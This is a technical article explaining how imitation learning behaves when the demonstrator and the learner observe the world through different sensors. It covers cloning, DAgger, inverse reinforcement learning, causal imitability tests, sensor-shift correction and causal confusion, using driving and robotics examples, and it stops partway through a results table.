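# When demonstrator and learner perceive the world differently: what safety knowledge transfers

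## Demonstrators, learners and what each can observe

Imitation learning is a family of methods for training a machine to perform a task from recorded examples of another agent performing it. The agent that supplies the examples, usually a person but sometimes a program, is the demonstrator, and the system that trains on them is the learner. People can often show a task that they could not program, and *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) gives this as the motive for the whole field. In one early success, the ALVINN project of 1988 at Carnegie Mellon University, a neural network with a single hidden layer of five units learned to steer a vehicle from camera images. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) lists robotics, driving, video games, medical treatment and text generation among the later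 uses.

Demonstration is an attractive way to teach safe conduct. Few drivers could write down how much room to give a cyclist on a wet road, yet most give some, and a recording captures it. But the room they give depends on what they noticed. A machine with different sensors may detect none of it, or may detect a danger that the driver missed.

### States, observations and policies

The state of the world, *s*, is everything that bears on what happens next: the positions and speeds of the cars, the ice on the road, the siren two streets away. An agent works from an observation, *o* = *f*(*s*), which is the part of the state that its sensors deliver. The function *f* differs from agent to agent, and everything it can deliver makes up the agent's observation space. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven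 Imitation Learning*, treat two agents' observations as two views of one state, each with a common and a private part. With D for the demonstrator and L for the learner,

*o*_D = [*c*, *p*_D] and *o*_L = [*c*, *p*_L].

When a robot must avoid collisions, the relative positions of the obstacles might belong to *c*. Mammadov and colleagues also assume that, once *c* is known, neither the demonstrator's nor the learner's private observations give any information about the other's. This simplifies the mathematics but is not always true. For example, if a person smells burning and a robot's thermal sensor registers heat from the same fire, each private observation gives information about the other.

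A policy, π, is a rule that maps an observation to an action, or to a probability for each action, π(*a* | *o*). A demonstration is a record of what the demonstrator encountered and did, ideally a sequence of observations paired with actions. Researchers often write π(*a* | *s*), as if agents observed the state directly. This shorthand is harmless when the demonstrator and learner observe the same things, but otherwise it obscures the fact that two states that look different to the demonstrator may look identical to the learner.

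Distribution shift is a change in how often situations occur between training and use. In imitation learning, the learner's own behaviour causes this shift, which is usually called covariate shift. A careful driver rarely drifts onto the verge, so the recordings contain few examples of steering back onto the road, but a learner that steers slightly worse ends up on the verge more often. A difference in sensors is a separate problem, which would remain even if the learner met exactly the same situations as the demonstrator.

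### Four ways to learn from a demonstrator

Behavioural cloning, the simplest method, applies supervised learning to the recorded pairs, training a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the observation. It is a form of off-policy imitation because it never trains on situations that the learner's own actions produce, and its errors can therefore compound. The standard bound, given by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), is that a policy that errs with probability ε in the demonstrator's situations can make up to *T*²ε mistakes, in expectation, over *T* steps of its own. With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 50, that is 2.5 mistakes, against 0.05 if errors did not compound. According to the review of later results in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior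 Cloning* (2025), compounding is fairly mild where states and actions are discrete, and a different loss function may remove the penalty for long tasks. In continuous control, such as moving a robot arm, errors can grow exponentially, and no change to the learning procedure alone prevents this.

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, as the remedy. The learner trains first on ordinary demonstrations. It then acts, alone or in alternation with the demonstrator, and the demonstrator labels each situation that arises with the action he or she would have taken. The learner retrains on the old and new pairs together, and the cycle repeats. This is on-policy imitation, and the learner's performance shortfall relative to the demonstrator grows as *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can worsen performance if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards.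 If the demonstrator can recover within a few steps, *u* is small. If the mistake is irreversible, as a crash can be, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the guarantee is then no better than that of cloning.

DAgger is still in use. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) used it to train language models of 4 and 8 billion parameters to repair software, with labels from a larger model. The two students resolved 27.3% and 29.8% of the problems in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points above the best rival training method. In that study, teacher and student read the same history of the task. When they don't, DAgger gives the student more labels but not the information it is missing. Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) suggest that cloning errors grow with the length of a task more because of misspecification than because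 of scarce data. Misspecification means that no policy available to the learner matches the demonstrator's. A learner that lacks an input the demonstrator relies on has this problem from the start.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, a numerical score for states and actions, under which the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal or nearly so. The learner can then use that reward to plan its own actions, including in situations that no demonstration covered. However, many rewards fit the same behaviour; a reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal. Another weakness is that researchers build the reward from features that inevitably omit some factors that mattered to the demonstrator, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

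Constraint inference, or inverse constrained reinforcement learning, usually takes the reward as known and infers prohibitions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it on a grid. A planner finds the shortest route to a goal. The demonstrator took a longer route, so the algorithm forbids some region that the planner crossed and the demonstrator avoided. The planner then finds a new route with that region forbidden, and the process repeats until its route matches the demonstration. Here too the answer is not unique. Forbidding every square the demonstrator never entered would explain the route perfectly but teach almost nothing, so algorithms favor the smallest set of prohibitions that makes the demonstrations probable.

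### Three sets of sensors

In *Causal Transfer for Imitation Learning and Decision Making under Sensor-shift*, Etesami and Geiger (2020) distinguish three sources of observation: the demonstrator's senses, the sensors that record the demonstrator, and the sensors the learner has when it is in use. In their example, drones film motorway traffic. The footage shows where every car goes but not the indicator lights, which the drivers can see.

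Any two of the demonstrator, the recording and the learner can match while the third differs. If a carmaker trains on the drone footage and fits its cars with cameras that read indicator lights as well as a driver does, the demonstrator and learner match, but the recording lacks the lights. If the company instead records its test drivers through the same cameras that its automated cars will use, the recording and learner match, but the drivers also hear sirens. If the test cars carry microphones and the cars on sale do not, the recording includes the sirens that the drivers heard, but the learner in use cannot detect them.

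These cases need different remedies. Better recording would fix the drone footage, because the learner could act on the missing information if the data contained it. For the car sold without microphones, the siren is privileged information, meaning that the engineers may use it in training but the finished policy cannot depend on it.

Recordings commonly leave out part of the experience they record. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that images and motor commands capture only part of an interaction, and that contact sensors reveal events that look ambiguous on camera. Videos of people at work normally don't include actions as commands that a robot could execute. Medical records can also leave out information that guided a decision. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which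 doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the dataset omits blood pressure, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning may infer that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the doctors choose badly, even though they all chose well based on their patients' blood pressure.

### Seeing a variable and setting it

Causal diagrams make such mistakes easier to find. Each has a point for every variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In a diagram of a simplified version of the motorway scene, L is the indicator light of a car ahead in the slow lane, A is whether the demonstrator in the fast lane accelerates or brakes, and Z is whether the car ahead pulls out. One arrow runs from L to A, because the demonstrator reacts to the light, and another runs from L to Z, because the car ahead pulls out when, and only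 when, it has signalled. No arrow joins A and Z. A circle around L marks it as missing from the recording. L is therefore a hidden confounder, an unrecorded variable that influences both the demonstrator's action and the outcome.

Let the light be on in 20% of encounters, and let the demonstrator brake whenever it is on and accelerate whenever it is off. In the footage, no car ever pulls out in front of an accelerating demonstrator:

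P(Z = pulls out | A = accelerates) = 0.

This is a fact about *seeing* A. To *set* A is to erase the arrow that leads into it and fix its value from outside, which the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl expresses as do(A). The car ahead follows its own plans regardless, so

P(Z = pulls out | do(A = accelerates)) = 0.2.

Anyone who mistakes the first quantity for the second will conclude that accelerating keeps the other car in its lane. Cloning from the same footage leads to a different error. A learner that cannot see the light can do no better than predict that the demonstrator accelerates 80% of the time. If it samples its actions at that rate, it accelerates into a car that is pulling out in 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, of encounters, though the demonstrator never did so.

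Recording the light would let the learner copy the demonstrator. The data still wouldn't show what happens when someone accelerates with the light on, because a careful driver never does that. Etesami and Geiger's general results assume that every combination of values occurs at least occasionally, and careful driving tends to violate that assumption. The arrows in the causal diagram determine whether imitation can succeed while L stays hidden, and there is a formal test for this.

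### Who can see the hazard

For any particular hazard there are four possibilities: both parties can observe it, only the demonstrator can, only the learner can, or neither can.

A driver and a camera can both see a pedestrian in plain view. If the recording also includes the pedestrian, the demonstration shows the danger together with the driver's response, and the learner has the information it needs to brake at the right moment. The learner may still make mistakes if it relies on something that merely accompanies the braking, such as a light on the dashboard.

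When only the demonstrator can observe the hazard, the demonstration shows the precaution but not what prompted it. Osa and colleagues describe a person who walks around an obstacle that the robot cannot detect. The robot learns the detour and takes it even when the way is clear, which is wasteful but harmless. If the obstacle was there in only some demonstrations, the robot's data contain identical observations followed by different actions, and no policy based on those observations can reproduce both. If the demonstrator was competent and consistent, this contradiction is evidence that something is missing from the data, but it does not reveal what.

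In the reverse case, a robot's thermal sensor registers a hot pipe that looks cold to the person teaching it. The person reaches across the pipe, and cloning teaches the robot to do the same. Constraint inference does worse because it assumes that the demonstrator obeyed every prohibition, so it marks every state the demonstrator entered as permitted, including the hot region. The demonstration can show how to do the task, but the person's failure to avoid the pipe is not evidence that the pipe is safe, because the person didn't perceive the heat.

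Black ice under fresh snow may be invisible to both the driver and the car's camera. A demonstration can then help only indirectly, through a recorded accident or through a general habit, such as slowing down on all snow, that also reduces the risk from ice.

### Action, reason and margin

A driver's caution has three parts that can transfer separately. Take a driver on a motorway at 90 km/h who stays 50 metres behind a lorry. The action is using the pedals to hold that gap. The reason is to avoid hitting the lorry if it brakes. The safety margin is the room left for error and surprise. Behavioural cloning copies the action. Inverse reinforcement learning and constraint inference are meant to infer the reason, but may treat the margin as part of it.

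How a learner stores the reason for avoiding something also matters. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the shortest path earns a reward of 10 but passes through a certain state, and the demonstrator always takes a second path that avoids the state and earns 9. A learner could infer that the state is forbidden or that entering it carries a penalty of, say, 1.5 points. Both fit the demonstrations, since the penalty would reduce the shortest path's reward to 8.5. In a new environment where the safe path earns only 8, a learner that inferred the penalty would enter the state, while one that inferred a prohibition would still avoid it. Entering would be disastrous if the state is a cliff but reasonable if it is a puddle, and the demonstrations alone cannot show which it is.

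Margins transfer least well, because they depend on circumstances and on the demonstrator's own abilities. Liu and colleagues note that cars merging on a highway can safely run closer together in slow, dense traffic but need more room at speed in bad weather. The gap a car needs also depends on how quickly it can react. The recording shows the driver 50 metres behind the lorry, but not how the driver arrived at that distance. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, and both vehicles brake equally hard, reaction time uses up 37.5 metres and leaves 12.5 to spare. An automated car that reacts in 0.3 seconds needs only 7.5 metres, so the copied gap is overcautious. One whose camera takes 2.5 seconds to detect braking through spray needs 62.5 metres, so the same gap is too short.

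## When imitation can succeed although the learner sees less

Drone footage of motorways doesn't show tail lights or indicators, although drivers react to both. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) used this kind of footage to study when a learner can do as well as a demonstrator who had more information. They found that this depends first on the arrows in the causal diagram, not on the amount of footage. With some diagrams the learner can do just as well despite seeing less, but with others even a perfect copy of the recorded behaviour may do no better than chance.

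### A perfect copy that earns half the reward

Zhang and colleagues reduce the scene to five variables, each either 0 or 1. V is the traffic as the drone records it, L is the tail light of the car in front, A is the demonstrator's action, and Y is the reward, which the drone doesn't record. U stands for everything else that affects the light. V and U are independent, and each equals 1 half the time. Exclusive or, written ⊕, gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match, and ¬ swaps 0 and 1.

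- L = V ⊕ U. The light depends on the traffic and on the unrecorded U.
- A = V ⊕ ¬L. The demonstrator chooses 1 if V and L match, and 0 if they differ.
- Y = A ⊕ V ⊕ L. The demonstrator's choice earns 1, and the opposite choice would earn 0.

| V | U | L | Demonstrator's action | Demonstrator's reward | Reward if the learner picks 0 | Reward if the learner picks 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
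| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The demonstrator earns 1 every time, but for each value of V, the footage contains action 1 in half the cases and action 0 in the other half. A clone that reproduces these frequencies exactly chooses each action with probability 0.5 and earns 0.5 on average. No other policy that uses only V does better, because substituting the formula for L into the formula for Y gives Y = A ⊕ U, and V carries no information about U. More footage would only measure the same frequencies more precisely.

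### The π-backdoor test

Let P(*y*) be the distribution of the demonstrator's reward, and P(*y* | do(π)) the distribution when a policy π chooses the actions instead. The demonstrator's performance is imitable if the recordings determine a policy, using only inputs available to the learner, for which

P(*y* | do(π)) = P(*y*)

in every model that fits the causal diagram. The arrows don't show how strong each influence is, so the policy has to work whatever the strengths are. It also reproduces the demonstrator's failures. If the demonstrator crashes once in a thousand trips, a successful imitator does too.

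To test for imitability, delete every arrow that leaves the action A. The action then has no effects, so any association that remains between A and Y comes from elsewhere, typically from a shared cause. Let K be a set of variables that the learner can observe before it acts. K is π-backdoor admissible if knowing K removes the association:

(Y ⊥ A | K) in the diagram without the arrows out of A,

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given".

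Readers can check this on the diagram by following each path between A and Y. Including a shared cause in K blocks the path through it, and so does including a variable in the middle of a chain of causes. But a path through a collider, a variable at which two arrows meet, stays blocked unless K includes the collider or one of its effects. For example, a flat battery and an empty tank are unrelated faults, but once a driver knows that the car won't start, finding petrol in the tank makes a flat battery more likely.

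Zhang and colleagues proved that the demonstrator's performance is imitable if and only if an admissible K exists. The imitating policy is then π(*a* | *k*) = P(*a* | *k*), which is ordinary behavioural cloning with K as the input. Cloning therefore works whenever the learner observes everything the demonstrator acted on.

The tail-light diagram fails the test. It contains the path A ← L → Y, because the light affects both what the driver does and which action is right. Only L could block that path, and the drone doesn't record L.

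If we remove the arrow from L to Y, the diagram fits a case where the light flickers because of a loose wire and drivers ease off slightly at each flicker. The traffic V may still affect both the light and the outcome, but K = {V} blocks that path, so the test succeeds. The clone eases off as often as the drivers did but at different moments, and this difference in timing does not affect the outcome.

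Imitation thus fails when a hidden variable is linked to the outcome by some route other than the demonstrator's action. Most warnings of danger are linked to the outcome in this way. For example, a driver brakes for a child in the road because the child would otherwise be hurt.

The test also shows which inputs to leave out. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues added a car in the left-hand lane. The drone records this car's braking, which depends on both the hidden tail light and the weather, and the weather also affects the reward. The braking is therefore a collider, and using it as an input opens a path between action and reward. A policy based only on the speed of the car in front matched the demonstrator's reward distribution almost exactly, with a total difference in probabilities of 0.0018. A clone that also used the left-hand car's braking differed by 0.2937.

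### Matching a result without being able to predict it

A learner may be able to match the demonstrator even when it cannot predict how well a policy will perform. Prediction depends on whether the policy's effect is identifiable, meaning that the diagram and the recordings together determine it uniquely. Recordings used for imitation learning usually omit the reward, and Zhang and colleagues show that the reward's distribution under a new policy is then never identifiable.

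Suppose a driver's throttle use affects only the car's speed, speed affects punctuality, and nobody recorded punctuality. A learner that uses each throttle setting as often as the driver did will produce the same speeds and therefore the same punctuality, even though nobody can calculate from the data how often either arrives on time.

The reverse can also happen, where the effects of policies are identifiable but imitation fails. Let a hidden coin toss U determine the action, so that A = U, let the action set an intermediate variable W = A, and let the reward be Y = U ⊕ ¬W. The demonstrator always earns 1. If someone recorded the reward, an analyst could use W to work out the effect of any policy open to the learner, by a standard method called front-door adjustment. Every such policy earns 0.5 on average, so none can match the demonstrator.

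An analyst can sometimes use the actual probabilities to find a policy that matches the demonstrator's performance, even when the diagram alone can't guarantee that one exists. Zhang and colleagues give a noisier version of the same diagram in which the demonstrator earns 0.82 on average. The recorded data are enough to establish that always choosing action 0 also earns 0.82, while a clone that copied the demonstrator's mix of actions would earn only about 0.70. If the reward is missing from the data, a recorded variable that carries all of the action's influence on the reward can sometimes take its place. Some policies may therefore still do well when the π-backdoor test fails, although the diagram alone doesn't guarantee it.

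### A hazard in one encounter out of a hundred

How badly a clone performs depends on how often the hidden hazard occurs. Suppose a set of situations all look the same to the learner, but 1% of them contain a hazard that the demonstrator can see, and the demonstrator brakes only in those. Even with unlimited data, cloning teaches the learner only that the demonstrator brakes 1% of the time in these situations. The learner can then either sample, braking at random in 1% of encounters, or always take the most likely action and so never brake.

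| Per 10,000 encounters | Demonstrator | Clone that samples | Clone that takes the likeliest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards it brakes for | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Hazards it misses | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Needless braking | 0 | 99 | 0 |
| Agreement with the demonstrator | 100% | 98.02% | 99% |

Both clones have lost nearly all of the demonstrator's protection, yet both agree with the demonstrator at least 98% of the time. The clone that never brakes has the higher prediction accuracy. Over 100 encounters, each clone has a 63% chance of missing at least one hazard.

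More generally, let *q* be the probability of a hazard given what the learner observes. A sampling clone misses hazards in *q*(1 − *q*) of encounters. A clone that takes the most likely action misses every hazard when *q* is below one half and none when *q* is above it. Partial information may therefore not help the second kind of clone. Suppose the camera shows when the car is passing a school, which happens in 4% of encounters, and all the hazards occur there. Near schools, *q* is then 25%. The sampling clone brakes for 25 of the 100 hazards, and the other clone brakes for none.

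A designer who knew how bad each mistake is could do better. If missing a hazard is *C* times as bad as braking needlessly, braking every time is worthwhile when *qC* > 1 − *q*. That requires *C* to be above 99 when *q* is 1%, but only above 3 near the schools. Cloning cannot make this comparison, because demonstrations record what the demonstrator did and not how bad each mistake would be. They also don't show the learner how a careful person drives when hazards are present but out of sight, because the demonstrator could always see them.

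### An unheard horn, and actions in sequence

A learner can do without a sense if it can observe the same information another way. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, describe a driver who looks ahead and listens for horns, and a self-driving car that has cameras but no microphone. Let F, B and S be the traffic in front, behind and to the side, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The horn is H = F ⊕ B ⊕ S, the driver's action is A = H, and the reward is Y = ¬A ⊕ F ⊕ B ⊕ S, so the driver always earns 1.

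A car with cameras on every side can calculate F ⊕ B ⊕ S, take the same action and earn 1 without hearing anything. In the test's terms, K = {F, B, S} blocks every path through the horn. If the car has no side cameras, S is hidden, and every policy earns 0.5. The cameras can replace the microphone only because F, B and S are the horn's only causes in the diagram. If people also sounded their horns at a cyclist hidden from every camera, the learner would miss that warning.

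Driving involves many actions, and testing each one separately can give the wrong answer about whether imitation will succeed. In an example from Kumor and colleagues, two hidden coin tosses U₁ and U₂ produce a recorded reading R = U₁ ⊕ U₂. The demonstrator's first action is A₁ = U₁ and the second is A₂ = R, so the reward, ¬(A₁ ⊕ A₂ ⊕ U₂), is always 1. The example passes an older criterion for predicting the effects of a series of actions, but a learner earns only 0.5 on average. It must choose A₁ without knowing U₁, and it cannot work out U₁ or U₂ separately from what it observes later.

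Kumor and colleagues replaced that criterion with the sequential π-backdoor, which checks the actions from last to first. For each action, the analyst chooses inputs and redraws the diagram with the learner's rule in place of the demonstrator's before moving to the preceding action. An action passes if its inputs block the paths described above or if it no longer affects the outcome in the redrawn diagram. They proved that imitation is possible if and only if every action passes, and they gave an efficient algorithm for finding suitable inputs.

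Because of the second way of passing, a later action can repair an earlier mistake. For example, suppose a driver picks a lane after hearing a traffic report on the radio, then takes whichever exit that lane leads to. A learner without a radio has to guess the lane. If a road sign later gives the same information while the car can still reach either exit, the learner should choose its exit by the sign and ignore its current lane. The lane then has no effect on where the car ends up. Imitation fails if the sign comes after the exit, or if being in the wrong lane can itself cause a crash, since no later action can undo the crash.

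The losses of one half in these examples come from models that the researchers built to be as unfavourable as possible. Kumor and colleagues also drew 10,000 random models for each of four diagrams. In a diagram that allowed a later repair, cloning from the right inputs fell short of the demonstrator's average reward by 0.04%, and cloning from all available inputs fell short by 0.26%. In a diagram where imitation was impossible, the shortfall was 0.19%. "Not imitable" describes the worst model that a diagram permits, and most random models were much milder. However, dangerous situations differ from random models, because a hidden variable that determines whether braking saves a life has a strong effect on the outcome by definition.

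### Working back through a known sensor

So far the learner in use has lacked the demonstrator's information. If only the recording is poor, and the finished car will have sensors as good as the demonstrator's, the engineers may be able to reconstruct the demonstrator's policy. Etesami and Geiger showed how to do this when the characteristics of the recording sensor are known. With *o*_D for what the demonstrator observed and *o*_R for what the sensor recorded, their equation is

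P(*a*, *o*_R) = Σ P(*o*_R | *o*_D) P(*a*, *o*_D),

where the sum runs over all the values of *o*_D. The engineers can count the left-hand side in the data and measure P(*o*_R | *o*_D) by calibrating the sensor. They then solve for P(*a*, *o*_D) and divide by P(*o*_D) to get the demonstrator's policy.

Take the indicator light from the earlier motorway example, which is on in 20% of encounters and makes the demonstrator brake every time. Suppose the recording sensor reads the light correctly 90% of the time. In the data, braking coincides with a reading of "on" in 18% of encounters and with "off" in 2%. Accelerating coincides with a false "on" in 8%. A clone trained on these readings would learn to brake in 18/26, or 69%, of the cases where it reads "on", and would keep doing so after the engineers fitted a perfect camera. The equations for braking are

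0.9*x* + 0.1*y* = 0.18 and 0.1*x* + 0.9*y* = 0.02,

where *x* is the probability that the light is on and the demonstrator brakes, and *y* the probability that it is off and the demonstrator brakes. The solution is *x* = 0.2 and *y* = 0, which is the demonstrator's true rule.

When the recording distinguishes fewer values than the demonstrator could, there are more unknowns than equations, and many policies fit. Etesami and Geiger's algorithm finds the corner points of the set of solutions, and the demonstrator's policy must be one of these corners or a mixture of them. The resulting bounds on the policy can be very wide. If the sensor misses the light altogether, the only remaining equation is *x* + *y* = 0.2, which also fits a demonstrator who brakes only when the light is off.

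Etesami and Geiger faced this difficulty in a simulated driving test where the recording contained only a noisy measurement of the demonstrator's speed. To select one policy, they ruled out speeding up while the other car's indicator was on. They based this rule on their own knowledge of driving, not on the demonstrations.

They also propose a simpler substitute, which averages the recorded behaviour over the readings that each true observation would produce. It works with continuous measurements, and its divergence from the demonstrator's policy is at most I(A; O_D | O_R), the information about the action that the demonstrator's observation adds to the recording. In the example above, however, it would brake for only 63% of the lights, which is worse than the uncorrected clone.

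A similar equation constrains what each action causes, where *x* is now the full state of the world and *z* is the outcome: P(*z*, *a*, *o*_R) = Σ P(*o*_R | *x*) P(*z*, *a*, *x*). On real motorway trajectories with artificial sensor noise, the exact method for linear relationships predicted more accurately than averaging given enough data, but it varied more from sample to sample.

### What the demonstrator sees and what nobody sees

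A hidden confounder may be something that the demonstrator noticed or something that nobody did. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, treat the two separately and allow both to occur at once. Their example is airline pricing. Managers set profit margins with seasonal demand in mind, which the dataset omits. Operating costs also move the final price, but the managers don't know the current costs when they choose the margin. Shao and colleagues write the recorded action as

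*a*_t = π_D(*s*_t, *u*_t) + *e*_t,

where *s*_t is the recorded state, *u*_t is what only the demonstrator sees, and *e*_t is noise that nobody sees.

The learner should try to recover the influence of *u* and remove the influence of *e*. For example, *u* might be a hazard that the pilot steers away from, and *e* a gust that pushes the aircraft sideways. A learner that copies the gust's effect picks up a movement the pilot never intended, and one that averages out the hazard's effect loses a precaution.

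Noise is harmful because it can affect the state as well as the action. Suppose high fuel costs last for several weeks. They raised last week's price, which reduced sales, and they raise this week's price too. A clone finds high prices next to weak sales and learns to charge more when sales are weak. To break this link, Shao and colleagues use older history as an instrument, a variable that influences the learner's input but is unrelated to the noise and has no other route to the action. If noise fades within *k* steps, the history up to step *t* − *k* says nothing about today's noise. They therefore look for a policy π that satisfies

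E[*a*_t − π(*h*_t) | *h*_{t−k}] = 0,

where *h*_t is the full history up to now. In words, the policy's errors must average zero whatever happened *k* or more steps ago. The history also gives clues to *u*, such as the season, and such clues can be much stronger if the hidden condition stays fixed for a whole episode.

Shao and colleagues prove that over *T* steps the policy falls short of the demonstrator by at most *T*²(*c*εν + 2δ). Here ε is the remaining training error, ν grows as the instrument weakens, *c* reflects how much the noise disturbs behaviour, and δ measures how much about *u* cannot be inferred from the history. More data reduces ε but not δ.

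The experiments used a simulated pricing task and three simulated robots, with 40 demonstrations of 500 steps each. On the pricing task, ordinary cloning did little better than random, and giving it the history hardly helped. A method that removed the noise but ignored the season did better, and the new method came closest to the demonstrator. Its advantage nearly vanished when the noise lasted 20 steps, because history that old contained little information about current demand.

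The method assumes that the noise adds to the action and that someone knows a limit for *k*. Shao and colleagues warn that the first assumption often fails in healthcare. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (Zeng, Nie and colleagues, 2025) addresses the second. They found that an earlier method did much worse when the noise affected three actions in a row instead of the two it assumed, so they devised a way to choose the instrument from the data. Their procedure fits a policy with each candidate past state and checks whether the leftover errors are independent of that state. If all the relationships are linear and all the noise is normally distributed, every candidate passes, including the invalid ones.

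### How much depends on the diagram

The π-backdoor test requires a correct causal diagram. Kumor and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method and argue that any agent facing hidden variables needs some source of causal knowledge. This knowledge is easiest to get when the teacher is simulated, because engineers choose what it can observe, whereas someone has to guess what a human demonstrator noticed.

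Recordings often cannot correct a wrong guess. In the tail-light footage, V and A look like two unrelated coin tosses, just as they would if the drivers had chosen their actions on a whim. Copying the drivers loses no reward if they acted on a whim, but halves it if they watched the tail light. To tell the two cases apart, one has to know that drivers watch tail lights and have good reason to.

Imitation that looks impossible from the causal diagram alone can become possible if we also know that a variable has no effect in certain contexts. Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023), in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations*, consider a driver who obeys a speed limit that is missing from the learner's data. In heavy traffic the limit doesn't affect the driver's speed, so a learner can match the driver there, though not on an open road. In another example, a company ignores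 hidden demand when it sets prices during a recession. Data from recessions then show how price affects sales, and the learner can use this to choose prices at other times. In a synthetic test of a more complex version, their algorithm earned 1.358 on average, compared with 1.367 for the demonstrator and about 1.19 for two simpler imitators. But context-specific knowledge is harder to supply and to use. The ordinary test for imitability needs one independence check on the diagram. With context-specific knowledge, Jamshidi and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently.

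Experiments in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) illustrate the harm that omitting one arrow from a causal diagram can do. A simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze in wind that neither demonstrator nor learner can sense. The demonstrator senses which way its body is facing. The learner instead has a compass that the wind deflects. Because the wind also affects the robot's chances of reaching the goal, the compass is a collider, and under the correct diagram it is excluded from the learner's inputs. An engineer who forgot the arrow from wind to compass would see no reason to exclude it, especially as its readings help predict the demonstrator's turns.

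Tagor and colleagues trained four algorithms with the compass and four matching versions without it, then changed the wind. In a medium-sized maze, the versions without the compass reached the goal in 74% to 91% of attempts, compared with 88% for the demonstrator. All four versions with the compass scored 0%. The formal condition for imitability does not hold when the learner lacks a sense of direction, so the good results without the compass also confirm that a learner can come close to the demonstrator without a guarantee. Removing the misleading input made no clear difference in another task, where a simulated humanoid crossed a large maze during earth tremors that affected its vibration sensor. The demonstrator succeeded only 7% of the time, and the best score was 8% without the sensor and 5% with it, a difference within the margin of error.

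When the wind was the same as in the demonstrations, the versions with and without the compass performed about equally well, so a test under those conditions would not have exposed the fault. A mild change might not expose it either. With the compass error at 15% of full strength, three of the four algorithms that used the compass still reached the goal about 80% of the time in the medium maze. At half strength, all four succeeded between 0% and 40% of the time.

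## When the learner copies a correlate instead of the cause

In the maze experiments, the compass misled the robot because a hidden influence, the wind, affected both the compass readings and the outcome. An extra input can do harm even when the learner observes everything the demonstrator acted on. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose neural network learns to brake from camera images. The images show the road, any pedestrians, and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. An identical network, trained on the same images with the dashboard covered, responds to pedestrians and drives well.

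Causal confusion occurs when a learner relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action but does not cause it, such as a brake light that comes on because the driver brakes. Its typical symptom is that a learner with more information performs worse.

### Why held-out demonstrations don't expose the error

Developers usually test a clone on held-out demonstrations. Suppose a camera records ten images a second for an hour, giving 36,000 images, and the driver brakes 60 times for three seconds each. The brake light in each image shows whether the pedal was pressed a tenth of a second earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is therefore wrong twice per stop, once when the driver presses the pedal and once when the driver releases it. It makes 120 mistakes in the hour, for an accuracy of 99.67%. A policy that responds to pedestrians and other real reasons to brake, but is wrong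 on one image in a hundred, scores only 99%.

On the road, the light responds to the learner's own braking. It is off at the start, so the learner doesn't brake, and the light stays off. The policy with the higher accuracy misses all 60 stops. If a safety driver touched the pedal, the light would come on, and the car would then brake and never release.

In the notation for seeing and setting a variable,

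P(driver brakes | light on) = 29/30, but P(driver brakes | do(light on)) = 0.05.

Switching the light on by hand would not make the driver brake more often. Held-out recordings come from the same driver and contain the same link between light and pedal, so testing on more of them would not reveal the mistake.

Cloning would pass the π-backdoor test here, because the camera shows everything the driver reacted to. With enough recordings of every combination of pedestrian and light, a clone would learn that the light makes no difference. But the two rules disagree on only 120 of the 36,000 images, so getting those right barely lowers the average error that the network is trained to minimise. More demonstrations can therefore help here, although they could not have corrected the compass.

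### The experiments of 2019

De Haan and colleagues used five simulated tasks to reproduce the brake-light problem: MountainCar, in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley; Hopper, a one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The demonstrators were programs trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers added the demonstrator's previous action to the learner's input, as an extra number in MountainCar and Hopper and as a digit drawn on the screen in the Atari games. The control version replaced the number with random noise and left the game screen unaltered.

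All the learners predicted held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. Learners that didn't see the previous action approached the demonstrator's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while those that saw it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the learner that saw the previous action predicted the demonstrations better but played worse.

The same pattern had appeared in a more realistic setting. Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019), in *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, trained cars in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One version of the learner received the car's recent path as well as the current overhead view. De Haan's team reproduced the results as evidence of causal confusion:

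| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

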